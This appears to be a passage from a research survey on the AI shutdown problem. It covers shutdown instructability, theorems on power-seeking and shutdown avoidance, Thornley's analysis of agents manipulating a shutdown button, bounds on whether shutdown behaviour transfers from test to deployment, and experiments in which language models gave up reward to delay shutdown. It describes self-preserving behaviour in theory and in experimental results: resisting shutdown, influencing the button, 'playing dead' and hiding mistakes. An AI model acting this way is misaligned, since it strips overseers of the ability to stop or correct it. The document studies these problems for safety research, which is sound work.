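Carey and Everitt set out conditions under which obeying shutdown requests guarantees that the human is no worse off than a neutral baseline. Their model separates the human's request from the shutdown event, which occurs only when the agent and all its subagents have stopped. The agent makes one decision before the request and another after it. The first decision can influence whether the human requests shutdown, and can create subagents that make a later shutdown impossible. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

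- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its subagents shut down with probability 1. This must hold even for requests that the human would not normally make.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to the human, continuing would be worse in expectation than stopping. An agent that hides its mistakes fails this condition.
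- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution ensure that the human's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does so. In all other cases, the outcome is at least as good as stopping. The policy is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has an expected utility of at least zero if the agent is cautious.

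This is a much stronger requirement than eventually reaching an off state. The machine that ignores nine requests in ten reaches Off with probability 1 but is not obedient. Gunter and colleagues say that their definition of shutdown guarantees neither obedience nor vigilance, though a modeller can include the third condition by counting only harmless shutdowns as safe.

The stronger guarantee is harder to check because vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, which a designer usually cannot write down. Vigilance also depends on the particular human as well as the agent. Obedience does not involve the human's values, but someone still has to define what counts as shutdown. Carey and Everitt observe that suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has passed its work to other agents may achieve nothing.

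## Theorems on which policies avoid shutdown

In the three-state machine, the reward for Off determines whether the optimal policy is to ignore requests, wait for them or stop without being asked. Often nobody knows the rewards in advance, for instance because the agent does not exist yet. Several theorems therefore cover many reward functions at once and identify what is optimal for most of them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best known, which proves that in many environments with a shutdown state, avoiding that state is optimal for most reward functions.

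### Counting reward functions

Suppose an agent in a state called Start can either switch off or go to Menu, where it picks job A, B or C and then does that job forever. Off and the three jobs are loops (states the agent can remain in), each with its own reward per step.

Switching off yields Off's reward at every later step. Going to Menu yields Menu's reward once and the best job's reward from then on. After multiplying both returns by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which leaves their order the same, staying on is better when

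$$(1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{Menu}} + \gamma \max(r_A, r_B, r_C) > r_{\text{Off}}$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, Menu's reward hardly matters, and the agent heads for whichever of the four loops has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each loop is equally likely to have the highest. The agent therefore avoids shutdown with probability 3/4.

A less patient agent avoids shutdown less often. For rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding shutdown is $1/2 + \gamma/4$. This is 0.725 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and falls towards 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 0, where the agent cares only about the next reward.

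Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" without using a probability distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four loops in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to Off in 6 of these assignments and to a job in the other 18. An option is optimal for most reward functions if, for any choice of rewards, at least as many assignments make it optimal as make the alternative optimal.

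The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes Off the best loop, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A the best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour Off. Here one can also swap Off with B or with C, and the three swaps together account for the ratio of 18 to 6.

The general result covers any finite MDP in which the agent maximises its average reward, the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the agent can reach a given loop and at least one other, then for most reward functions it is not optimal to end up in the given loop. This applies even to harmless loops, such as a robot standing idle in the middle of a room. Most reward functions do not make it optimal for the robot to stay on that spot forever, although it may well pass through it. The agent cannot leave Off, however, so to end up in any other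 loop it must never enter Off.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a moment in Pac-Man when a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of loops. Going left is not optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, though few of these resemble the game's real scoring.

For discount factors further below 1, their theorem requires more symmetry, in that the part of the environment reachable through one action must contain a copy of the part reachable through the other, with the same timing. The example above lacks this symmetry because the jobs are two steps away and Off is one step away.

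### Which rewards are likely

The 3/4 figure relies on treating Off like any other state when assigning rewards. Suppose a designer fixes the reward for Off at 0.9, while the rewards for the jobs are still random between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ near 1, the agent switches itself off whenever all three jobs are worth less than 0.9, which happens with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

This does not contradict the theorem. The designer's scheme can be rearranged by giving the fixed 0.9 to A, B or C instead, and in each of those three versions the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of 91%. The agent is therefore more likely to stay on than to shut down in three of the four versions, all except the one the designer built.

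Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting the rearrangements of an agent's values that favour an option is therefore almost no guide to what an actual agent will do. Someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her may value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make robbery attractive, but that does not mean this person could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. The same may be true of an agent that has some capacity to learn values and is trained in a reasonable environment.

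Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that good rewards may be hard to specify. The three-state machine partly supports this, since the reward for Off had to be between 0.917 and 1.111 for the machine to work until somebody asked it to stop. But this argument concerns how designers make mistakes, so it needs evidence about designers and training. The theorem provides a default for someone who knows nothing about how the rewards for Off and the alternatives came about.

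### What counts as one outcome

The count also depends on how many states the modeller uses to represent shutdown. In the example above, if Off consisted of $k$ loops instead of one, the agent would avoid it with probability $3/(3+k)$, which is 3/4 for one loop, 1/2 for three and 1/5 for twelve. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most reward functions would then make it optimal to enter Dreamland.

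Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the argument works for Dreamland, designers can solve the problem by providing a Dreamland. It might instead fail because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them alike. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour, and the original argument fails too.

A defender could reply that we should count only states that differ in ways an agent might plausibly care about. Being off would then count as one outcome, however many states represent it, and the three jobs would count as three. This is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about what agents are likely to care about, which the transition function does not contain.

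This problem is worse when rewards depend on the whole history. In the example, suppose that every state after Start offers three actions, which select a job in Menu and change nothing in Off or in the jobs. Suppose also that every possible history gets an independent random score and that the agent chooses the history with the highest score. The probability that the agent avoids Off then depends on what the histories record.

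| What a history records | Histories through Off | Histories through Menu | Probability of avoiding Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| States only | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| States and actions, for five steps after Start | 243 | 243 | 1/2 |
| The same, but recording no actions in Off | 1 | 243 | 99.6% |

The environment is the same in all three rows. The middle row is the strangest because it allows goals that depend on what the agent does after it is shut down. A standard MDP permits such goals because the agent formally takes an action at every step, even in an absorbing state. If goals can distinguish any two histories, including those that differ only in actions after shutdown, the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears, and it returns only when the modeller restricts what goals can be about.

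### From staying on to seizing resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture that for $\gamma$ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, which goes well beyond avoiding Off. In the example, the agent stays on with probability 3/4 and then does a job, but there are no resources for it to take.

Their definition of power does not fill the gap. A state's power is roughly the best return available from it, averaged over reward functions and excluding the reward for the state itself. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and Menu has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the best of three. An agent that wants to save whales therefore has more power in Menu than in Off. As Thorstad points out, seeking such power is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity.

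In some environments, seeking power is optimal for only a minority of reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the route to the less powerful state has a 2/3 chance of being optimal, because the other route is a detour for most goals.

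One can extend the counting argument to resources by adding them to the model. Suppose Menu also leads to a state called Seize, from which the agent can reach twelve jobs it could not reach otherwise. There are now sixteen loops, and for a patient agent with independent rewards the best one is behind Seize with probability 12/16. This result depends on how many new jobs the modeller puts behind Seize. If Seize led only to the original three jobs, the count would give no reason to go there. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

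Thorstad objects more broadly that avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity belong to different steps of the argument for catastrophe. If an agent already has a catastrophic goal, its tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might fail to stop it. That tendency does not show that agents are likely to have such goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands whether or when power-seeking policies disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

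### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the swapping argument does not require an optimal agent. The result applies to decision procedures with an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from Off to the jobs if, whenever a parameter makes it favour Off, some rearrangement of that parameter makes it favour the jobs. If $n$ rearrangements always do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then in every family of rearranged parameters, at least $n$ times as many make the procedure favour the jobs as make it favour Off. For the optimal agent in the example, $n$ is 3.

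The theorems apply to many decision procedures. An agent that minimises its reward picks the worst of the four loops, which is Off in a quarter of all reward assignments. An agent that picks a loop at random has a 3/4 chance of picking a job, whatever the rewards are. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6 and Pac-Man dies only if it is 1, so he survives for five of the six values. According to Turner's website, turntrout, the theorems also cover agents that settle for a good enough option and, under certain modelling assumptions, agents trained by reinforcement learning.

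Because the result is so broad, it is weak evidence about an agent's motives. The agent that chooses at random is not protecting anything, yet it avoids Off as often as the one that maximises reward. Both tend to avoid Off because there are three jobs and only one Off state.

The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always picks Off, or to an agent trained to stop on request whatever its task, because neither is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning algorithms will be more retargetable, because useful systems can take on many tasks. But designers need an agent that they can redirect from one task to another, which does not require that a change of task could also lead it to avoid shutdown. Whether training can produce the first kind of flexibility without the second is an empirical question.

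The theorem also requires the rearranged parameters to belong to the set under consideration, which brings back the problem of likely rewards. If designers only use reward functions that rank Off above the jobs, every swap produces a reward function outside that set, and the theorem does not apply.

Turner's view of these results has changed. In a doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) concluded from them that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. Turner later wrote on the website that the paper on optimal policies strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent pursues. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli's paper explains that adjusting a policy with rewards does not ensure that the resulting agent will try to obtain reward in new situations.

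Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment and has added disclaimers to the first paper. Turner still stands by the mathematics, however, and thinks the second paper might apply to realistic agents. A footnote from September 2024 says Turner has become less pessimistic about the technical side of alignment. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) also rejects a different counting argument, about whether training will produce deceptive AI systems.

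Even before this change of view, Turner used the theorem to guide design as well as to make predictions. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Turner cited it as a reason to doubt that maximising an objective is the right way to think about building a safe AI.

### Trained agents in new situations

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to connect the counting argument to training. They assume that an agent learns some goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its trainers used. The learned goal must make the agent's behaviour optimal in the states it visited during training. Many goals satisfy this condition, because the training data do not constrain rewards in unvisited states.

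The agent then arrives in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it cannot return to any state it saw in training, and that the shutdown state is also new. If a learned goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent can revisit indefinitely makes carrying on optimal, without changing the training behaviour. If there are $n$ such revisitable states, each goal that makes shutdown optimal corresponds to $n$ goals that make carrying on optimal. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This lower bound is 3/4 with three revisitable states, as before, and 99% with 99.

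In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, while Turner and colleagues' Off state yields its reward at every step. If the three jobs are directly available from the new state and $\gamma$ is 0.9, doing a job forever is worth ten times its reward per step, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best job. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens once in 4,000 cases, so the agent avoids shutdown 99.975% of the time, well above the guaranteed lower bound of 3/4.

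Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. If the rewards in this example were drawn uniformly between −1 and 0 instead, the agent would avoid shutdown only 14% of the time, since a single penalty is usually better than one that recurs forever. As in Martin and colleagues' theorems on death, the sign of the rewards matters because rewards stop at shutdown. If Off yielded its reward at every step, the agent would avoid shutdown 75% of the time in both cases.

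The value of $n$ is also a modelling choice. Describing the same room with a finer grid adds revisitable states, which brings the fraction closer to 1 even though the agent is the same.

The most criticised assumption is that training picks a goal at random, with equal chances, from all those compatible with the training data. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that this amounts to assuming that agents learn nothing from experience about situations they have not met. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will know not to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. Modern AI systems likewise learn general features such as theft and danger, and use them to respond to new cases. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in many situations may well honour them in new ones.

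Krakovna and Kramar list equal chances among their simplifying assumptions and ask for work on how often it holds. They also point to other researchers' experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. This shows that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined in a way that matters later, but it does not support the assumption of equal chances. An agent with random rewards for unfamiliar states would have behaved erratically in the new levels, whereas this one competently followed a simple rule that had worked before. Predicting what a trained agent will do about shutdown would require knowing which rules training favours, and counting reward functions does not provide that knowledge.

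### Preferences over whole trajectories

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, models a trained agent as having beliefs about what its actions will lead to and preferences over the results, with no reward function. The preferences apply to trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and to lotteries, which give each trajectory a probability. Such preferences are more general than a discounted sum of rewards because they can depend on anything that happens along a trajectory.

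The agent is in a state where it can *leave* a shutdown button alone, try to *prevent* people from pressing it, or try to *cause* them to press it. For example, the chance that somebody presses the button might be 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. If somebody does, the agent shuts down immediately, and otherwise it carries on. The three actions differ only in these probabilities, so the agent gives up nothing in order to manipulate the button.

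Thornley's first theorem has six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and evaluates its present actions accordingly |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It does not care whether it tried to influence the button, if everything else is the same |
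| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It does not mind moving probability between lotteries it is indifferent between |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X instead of Y |

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably choose *prevent* if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and *cause* if it prefers what happens when somebody does. In the example, *prevent* gives a 90% chance of carrying on, compared with 50% for *leave* and 10% for *cause*. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers carrying on will favour the 90% chance. The remaining conditions ensure that no other difference between the actions affects its choice.

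The theorem covers both agents that prefer to stay on and agents that prefer to be shut down, so it does not imply that agents prefer to stay on. Under the theorem, only an agent with neither preference would leave the button alone. Thornley's second theorem implies that such an agent is hard to build if its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent whose job is to discover between zero and five facts might prefer more facts to fewer among short trajectories, and likewise among long ones. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a long one with three to the short one with three. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the remaining pairs, of which there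 are at least 30, it prefers one trajectory to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

In the three-state machine, the utility-indifference payment avoided this problem only because continued work always had the same value. Thornley suggests giving up completeness instead. Researchers have since tested this idea by training agents to be neutral about when they stop.

In practice, interfering with a button takes time and effort. Thornley's third theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes spend that time and effort. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and places no value on an extra step in which it discovers nothing. Then it prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering 50 facts and then shutting down, so it would give up those 50 facts to keep running. More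 patient agents would give up more. Thornley considers training impatient agents as a possible solution, but notes that impatience also makes them less useful.

Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is the condition most open to challenge. Preferences over trajectories can depend on past actions, so an agent could dislike having interfered with the button. Thornley accepts that designers might train such an aversion but doubts that they could rely on it. An agent that has learned not to block access to a button might still dissuade people from pressing it, build a decoy or get another agent to interfere. An aversion strong enough in training could also give way when an unusually valuable opportunity comes up.

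Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* challenges the condition in another way, by adding an earlier step at which a human may ask the agent to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found on the pavement, but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that generally prefers to carry on may prefer to stop once somebody has asked.

The request can change the agent's behaviour in two ways. First, it may be evidence that carrying on would lead to something bad, as in the off-switch game. This is consistent with Thornley's theorem, which implies that an agent that now prefers the button to be pressed will try to make that happen. Second, the request becomes part of the trajectory. If two trajectories both begin with a request and differ only in whether the agent then tried to prevent people from pressing the button, an agent that cares about people's wishes prefers the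 one in which it did not try. This preference violates the theorem's indifference condition, so the theorem does not apply.

Thornley's doubts about training an aversion to interference also apply to training respect for requests, which could turn out to be narrow or weak too. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train a specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and to resist requests to stop, and that failing to do everything people want is very different from having those dispositions. They disagree partly because they apply different standards. Thornley wants assurance that a powerful agent will leave the button alone, so it is not enough for him that an agent seems likely to respect requests. Thorstad wants evidence that agents would resist shutdown when their actions threaten a catastrophe, which the theorems do not provide.

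## Theorems on whether shutdown behaviour carries over from testing to deployment

In practice, assurance that an agent will shut down usually comes from testing. A successful test is reassuring only if the agent also shuts down in deployment, where its surroundings are never quite the same. Gunter and colleagues prove two theorems about when shutdown behaviour carries over, one for near-optimal policies for a known reward function and one for a fixed policy, such as a language model. Both theorems show that small enough changes to the MDP do little harm to shutdown behaviour. How reassuring this is depends on how one measures a change and how small it has to be.

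### A distance between MDPs

For near-optimal policies, Gunter and colleagues use the bisimulation distance. Two states are close if each action gives a similar reward in both and leads to a similar future. The distance between states $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big[c_R\,|R(s_1,a) - R(s_2,a)| + c_T\,W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\,P(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second, $W_d$, is the distance between the two distributions over next states. Moving an amount of probability $m$ between two states adds $m$ times the distance between them, and $W_d$ is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1, and $c_T$ is at least as large as the discount factor. The definition is circular because $W_d$ depends on the distances being defined, so we find them by starting with every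 distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly, as value iteration does for values.

For example, suppose a machine has a single job. In the state Job, it can *finish*, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to Off, or *idle*, which gives no reward and leaves it in Job. In Off, both actions give no reward and leave the machine there. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the weights be 0.1 and 0.9.

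The distance between Job and Off is the larger of two totals, one for each action. Under *finish*, the rewards differ by 1 and both states lead to Off, so there is no probability to move and the total is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. Under *idle*, the rewards are equal, but Job leads to Job and Off leads to Off, so the total is 0.9 times the distance itself. This is always less than the distance, so the distance must equal the other total, 0.1.

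The same formula gives the distance between states in different MDPs. The distance between two whole MDPs is the largest distance from any state in either one to its nearest state in the other. The two MDPs can have different numbers of states, so the measure still applies when one state of the test environment splits into several in deployment.

The distance depends on the scale of the rewards, as Gunter and colleagues acknowledge. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, but the old and new versions of Job are then 0.1 apart, the same distance as between Job and Off.

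### The theorem for near-optimal policies

Gunter and colleagues call an MDP safe within $N$ steps, for a tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches the safe set in at most $N$ steps on average, even from the worst starting state.

In the example, a policy that finishes with probability $p$ at each step has a value of $p/(0.1 + 0.9p)$ in Job, where the best possible value is 1. This value is within 0.05 of the best only if $p$ is above 0.655, so the machine then reaches Off in at most 1.53 steps on average. The MDP is therefore safe within two steps for a tolerance of 0.05.

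By the theorem, if an MDP is safe within $N$ steps for a tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is some distance $\delta$ such that any MDP less than $\delta$ away from it is safe within $N+1$ steps for a tolerance of $\varepsilon/2$, provided that its safe set is isolated. A safe set is isolated if every state outside it is more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ away from every state inside it.

Suppose *finish* fails once in a hundred attempts in deployment, leaving the machine in Job with its reward. The new MDP is 0.0009 from the old one, and every policy within 0.025 of optimal still reaches Off in under 1.3 steps on average.

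The proof limits how much probability a change can move. Moving an amount $m$ to a state other than the original state's match increases the total size of the change by at least $m$ times the distance between that state and the match. If that distance is more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ and the total size is less than about $\delta$, $m$ must be less than about $\sqrt{\delta}$. All the transition probabilities then stay nearly the same, and so does the average time to reach Off.

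The theorem covers every policy that is near-optimal in the new MDP, including one that has kept learning there, rather than one particular agent carried over from the test. To apply it, one has to know the reward function that the agent is near-optimal for. Gunter and colleagues point out that this leaves unsolved the problem of agents that learn a different goal from the intended one. However, the known reward function need not reflect human values, as long as it favours shutdown.

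### A state that resembles Off

The theorem is false without the isolation condition. Gunter and colleagues prove this by adding a state that is almost the same as Off, except that the agent can leave it.

In the example, call this state Doze, and let *finish* lead there instead of to Off. In Doze, *idle* gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. The other action gives a reward of 0.001 and returns the machine to Job with probability 0.001. The distance between Doze and Off is 0.0019, as is the distance between the two MDPs. Replacing 0.001 with a small enough number makes both distances as small as one likes.

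Under the optimal policy, the machine now finishes the job, stays in Doze for a thousand steps on average, then returns to Job and starts again, never reaching Off. A tester who watched the machine for a hundred steps in Doze would see it return to Job in about one run in ten. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to the behaviour of digital organisms in evolution experiments.

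The construction is more drastic than its name suggests, because it redirects every route to Off. No policy can get there, even one that would otherwise have done so. If the machine could choose between Off and Doze when it finished, the optimal policy would still choose Doze, but choosing Off would lower its value by only 0.017. Some near-optimal policies would then shut down and others would play dead. The MDP would still be unsafe, because the definition of safety requires every near-optimal policy to shut down.

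The isolation condition excludes Doze because Doze is too close to Off. It also requires the new MDP to have a safe state, since if Doze replaced Off entirely, the safe set would be empty and therefore trivially isolated. Checking the condition in a real system would mean looking for standby modes, paused processes and anything else that resembles being off but that the agent could leave.

The counterexample works because bisimulation distance measures differences in reward, and being off differs very little in reward from being almost off. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, use a version of the same distance to limit how much return a policy loses when it moves to a new MDP:

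$$\text{loss in new MDP} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,D + \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L$$

Here $L$ is the policy's loss in the old MDP, compared with the optimal policy, and $D$ is the largest distance between a new state and the old state whose actions the policy copies there. This distance does not use the weight $c_R$, so Doze is 0.019 from Off. If the original optimal policy treats Doze like Off and idles there, the formula guarantees a loss of at most 0.38, and the actual loss is 0.019. The return is almost unchanged, but the probability of reaching Off falls from 1 to 0, so a bound on the loss does not guarantee that shutdown behaviour carries over.

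### How small a change has to be

The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\delta$ exists but doesn't give its size, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. For example, an agent that stops with probability 1/1,000 at each step takes 1,000 steps on average, and lowering that probability by one in a million adds about one step. Since the proof allows probabilities to shift by up to about $\sqrt{\delta}$, limiting the increase to about one step would require a $\delta$ of about $10^{-12}$.

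Computing the distance also takes a lot of computation. For two MDPs with a thousand states each, every round of the calculation takes on the order of $10^{16}$ operations per action in the worst case.

The definition of safety is also easy to satisfy. If we add a $1/N$ chance of shutdown to every step of any MDP, every policy reaches Off within $N$ steps on average, and the change to the MDP is tiny when $N$ is large. Gunter and colleagues give this example themselves and do not consider such an agent adequately safe. Like the machine that ignores nine requests in ten, it may do harm before it stops.

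### A language model as a fixed policy

The second theorem needs no reward function. It takes one policy, keeps it fixed and changes the MDP around it.

Gunter and colleagues build the MDP from a language model. Each of the model's internal layers turns the input text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A state consists of the embedding from one chosen layer and facts about the world that are hidden from the model. For example, the model might be given text saying that a process has stopped, when the hidden part of the state includes the fact that it is still running. The actions are tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model can produce. The policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to each token. The transition function determines the model's next input.

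Since the policy depends only on the embedding, it gives the same action probabilities in two states that differ only in hidden facts. If deployment inputs resemble test inputs, their embeddings should be close, and the model should give each token similar probabilities in both settings.

Language models give almost every token a nonzero probability, so requiring shutdown with probability 1 would classify nearly all of them as unsafe. The theorem therefore concerns the probability of ever reaching the safe set. Developers can estimate this probability for the test environment by running the model many times in a sandbox.

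A change in the mix of starting situations is easy to handle, because the overall shutdown probability is an average of the probabilities for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose a model shuts down in 99.9% of short tasks and 95% of long ones. If 10% of tasks are long in testing and 50% are long in deployment, the overall rate falls from 99.4% to 97.5%.

Changes to the embeddings and transitions are harder. Gunter and colleagues measure their combined size as

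$$\|\delta\mathcal{M}\| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|S|\,b\,\|\delta S\| + \|\delta T\|$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $\|\delta S\|$ is the total distance the embeddings move, and $\|\delta T\|$ is the sum of all the changes in transition probabilities. The number $b$ limits how much the policy's token probabilities can change in total per unit of movement in an embedding. The factor of a half appears because when some tokens gain probability, others must lose the same amount.

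### How fast the probability of shutdown can fall

For small enough changes, the theorem limits the fall in the probability of shutdown to $B$ times the size of the change, where

$$B = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)|S_{\text{safe}}|$$

$|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the states outside the safe set from which the agent can still reach it. Roughly, $\lambda$ is the fraction of the probability that remains among these states after each further step.

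If $\lambda = 0.999$ and there is one safe state, then

$$B = 1{,}000 \times 1{,}001 \times 1 = 1{,}001{,}000$$

To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by no more than 0.01, the change can be no larger than $0.01/1{,}001{,}000$, or about $10^{-8}$. With a thousand states and $b = 1$, moving the embeddings by a total of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ would reach this limit. That is an average of $2 \times 10^{-14}$ per state, far below the rounding error of the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks.

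Each step is one token, so this $\lambda$ corresponds to a run of about a thousand tokens, or a page or two of text. For a run of 100,000 tokens, $\lambda$ would be about 0.99999, and the allowance would shrink to about $10^{-12}$.

The bound is conservative. For example, suppose a machine has only one action, and at each step it stops with probability 0.001 and otherwise continues. In deployment, it also has a small chance at each step of entering a loop it can never leave. If that chance is about one in 100,000, the machine's probability of ever stopping falls to 0.99. Adding this chance of entering the loop is a change of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is about two thousand times larger than the bound allows. Even so, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would be hard to find by testing.

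The value of $B$ also depends on how the modeller defines the states. If each state is the embedding of all the text so far, no state can recur, because the text grows at every step. Then $\lambda$ is 0 and $B$ is only $2|S_{\text{safe}}|$, however long the run. But every possible text needs its own state, so $|S|$ is extremely large, and $|S|$ multiplies the effect of any movement in the embeddings.

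The bound also applies only to changes below a certain size, which the theorem does not specify, because larger changes could cut off a state's last route to the safe set. For example, a machine whose only way to stop is a one-in-a-billion chance at each step eventually stops with probability 1, but removing that chance reduces the probability to 0. A change of $10^{-8}$ is large enough to remove it, so one cannot assume that a change of that size is covered without examining the particular MDP. No similar bound limits increases in the probability of shutdown, since adding a tiny chance of stopping at each step to a machine that never stops raises that probability from 0 to 1.

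### How sensitive language models are

The theorem assumes that the policy's sensitivity has some finite limit $b$. Gunter and colleagues argue that language models satisfy this assumption, but concede that $b$ may be very large.

Research on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, supports both points. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the self-attention layers that relate each token to the others have no overall limit on their sensitivity, but they do have one if the inputs are bounded. That limit grows at most in proportion to the square root of the text's length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that bounded inputs are a reasonable assumption in practice because a model can receive only finitely many inputs.

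The sensitivity limits that researchers can prove for whole networks may be too large to use. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a model with 145 million parameters had a provable limit below 10 but reached only 21% accuracy at predicting internet text. To match the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model, the provable limit had to rise to $10^{264}$. The model's actual sensitivity may be far lower, but the theorem requires a limit that researchers can establish. Proving a useful limit for all the relevant embeddings is harder than calculating the sensitivity at one.

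More capable models are better at distinguishing test inputs from deployment inputs, so Gunter and colleagues expect these models' embeddings of the two to be further apart. The theorem would then guarantee less for the models for which a guarantee matters most. Developers can check whether this is happening by measuring the distance between embeddings directly.

The theorem also assumes that the model stays the same, so it does not cover fine-tuning after the test. Gunter and colleagues suggest that it could be extended using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers already use KL divergence to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original. Gunter and colleagues also suggest testing whether the theorems predict behaviour under changes too large for the proofs to cover.

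### Trained models in changed settings

Later experiments have examined larger changes, without using either distance. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained language models to be neutral about when they shut down, as Thornley had proposed. Each model attempted the same task 32 times, choosing each time when to shut down and how good the work it delivered would be. The reward shrank whenever the model repeated an earlier shutdown time, so the best strategy was to vary the time but always deliver the best work possible for the time chosen.

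This behaviour carried over well to new types of task in the same format. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the same shutdown time and 1 means choosing evenly between two, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored at most 0.06.

A second test changed the structure of the choice. In one example, a model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work worth 3 points, and a 35% chance of a late one, with work worth 9. It could change the chances to 25% and 75% by accepting 2 points less in either case. This would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because its work would be worth less whether shutdown came early or late. The table gives the share of answers in which the model gave up points to make a late shutdown more likely.

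| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Neutrality training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

An October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replaced earlier language-model results that partly reflected the order of the options. In the new results, neutrality training in every case reduced how often the models gave something up to delay shutdown, but all four still did so about two thirds of the time or more. The reduction was larger, at 17 to 27 percentage points, when delaying shutdown offered only a small gain in expected score.

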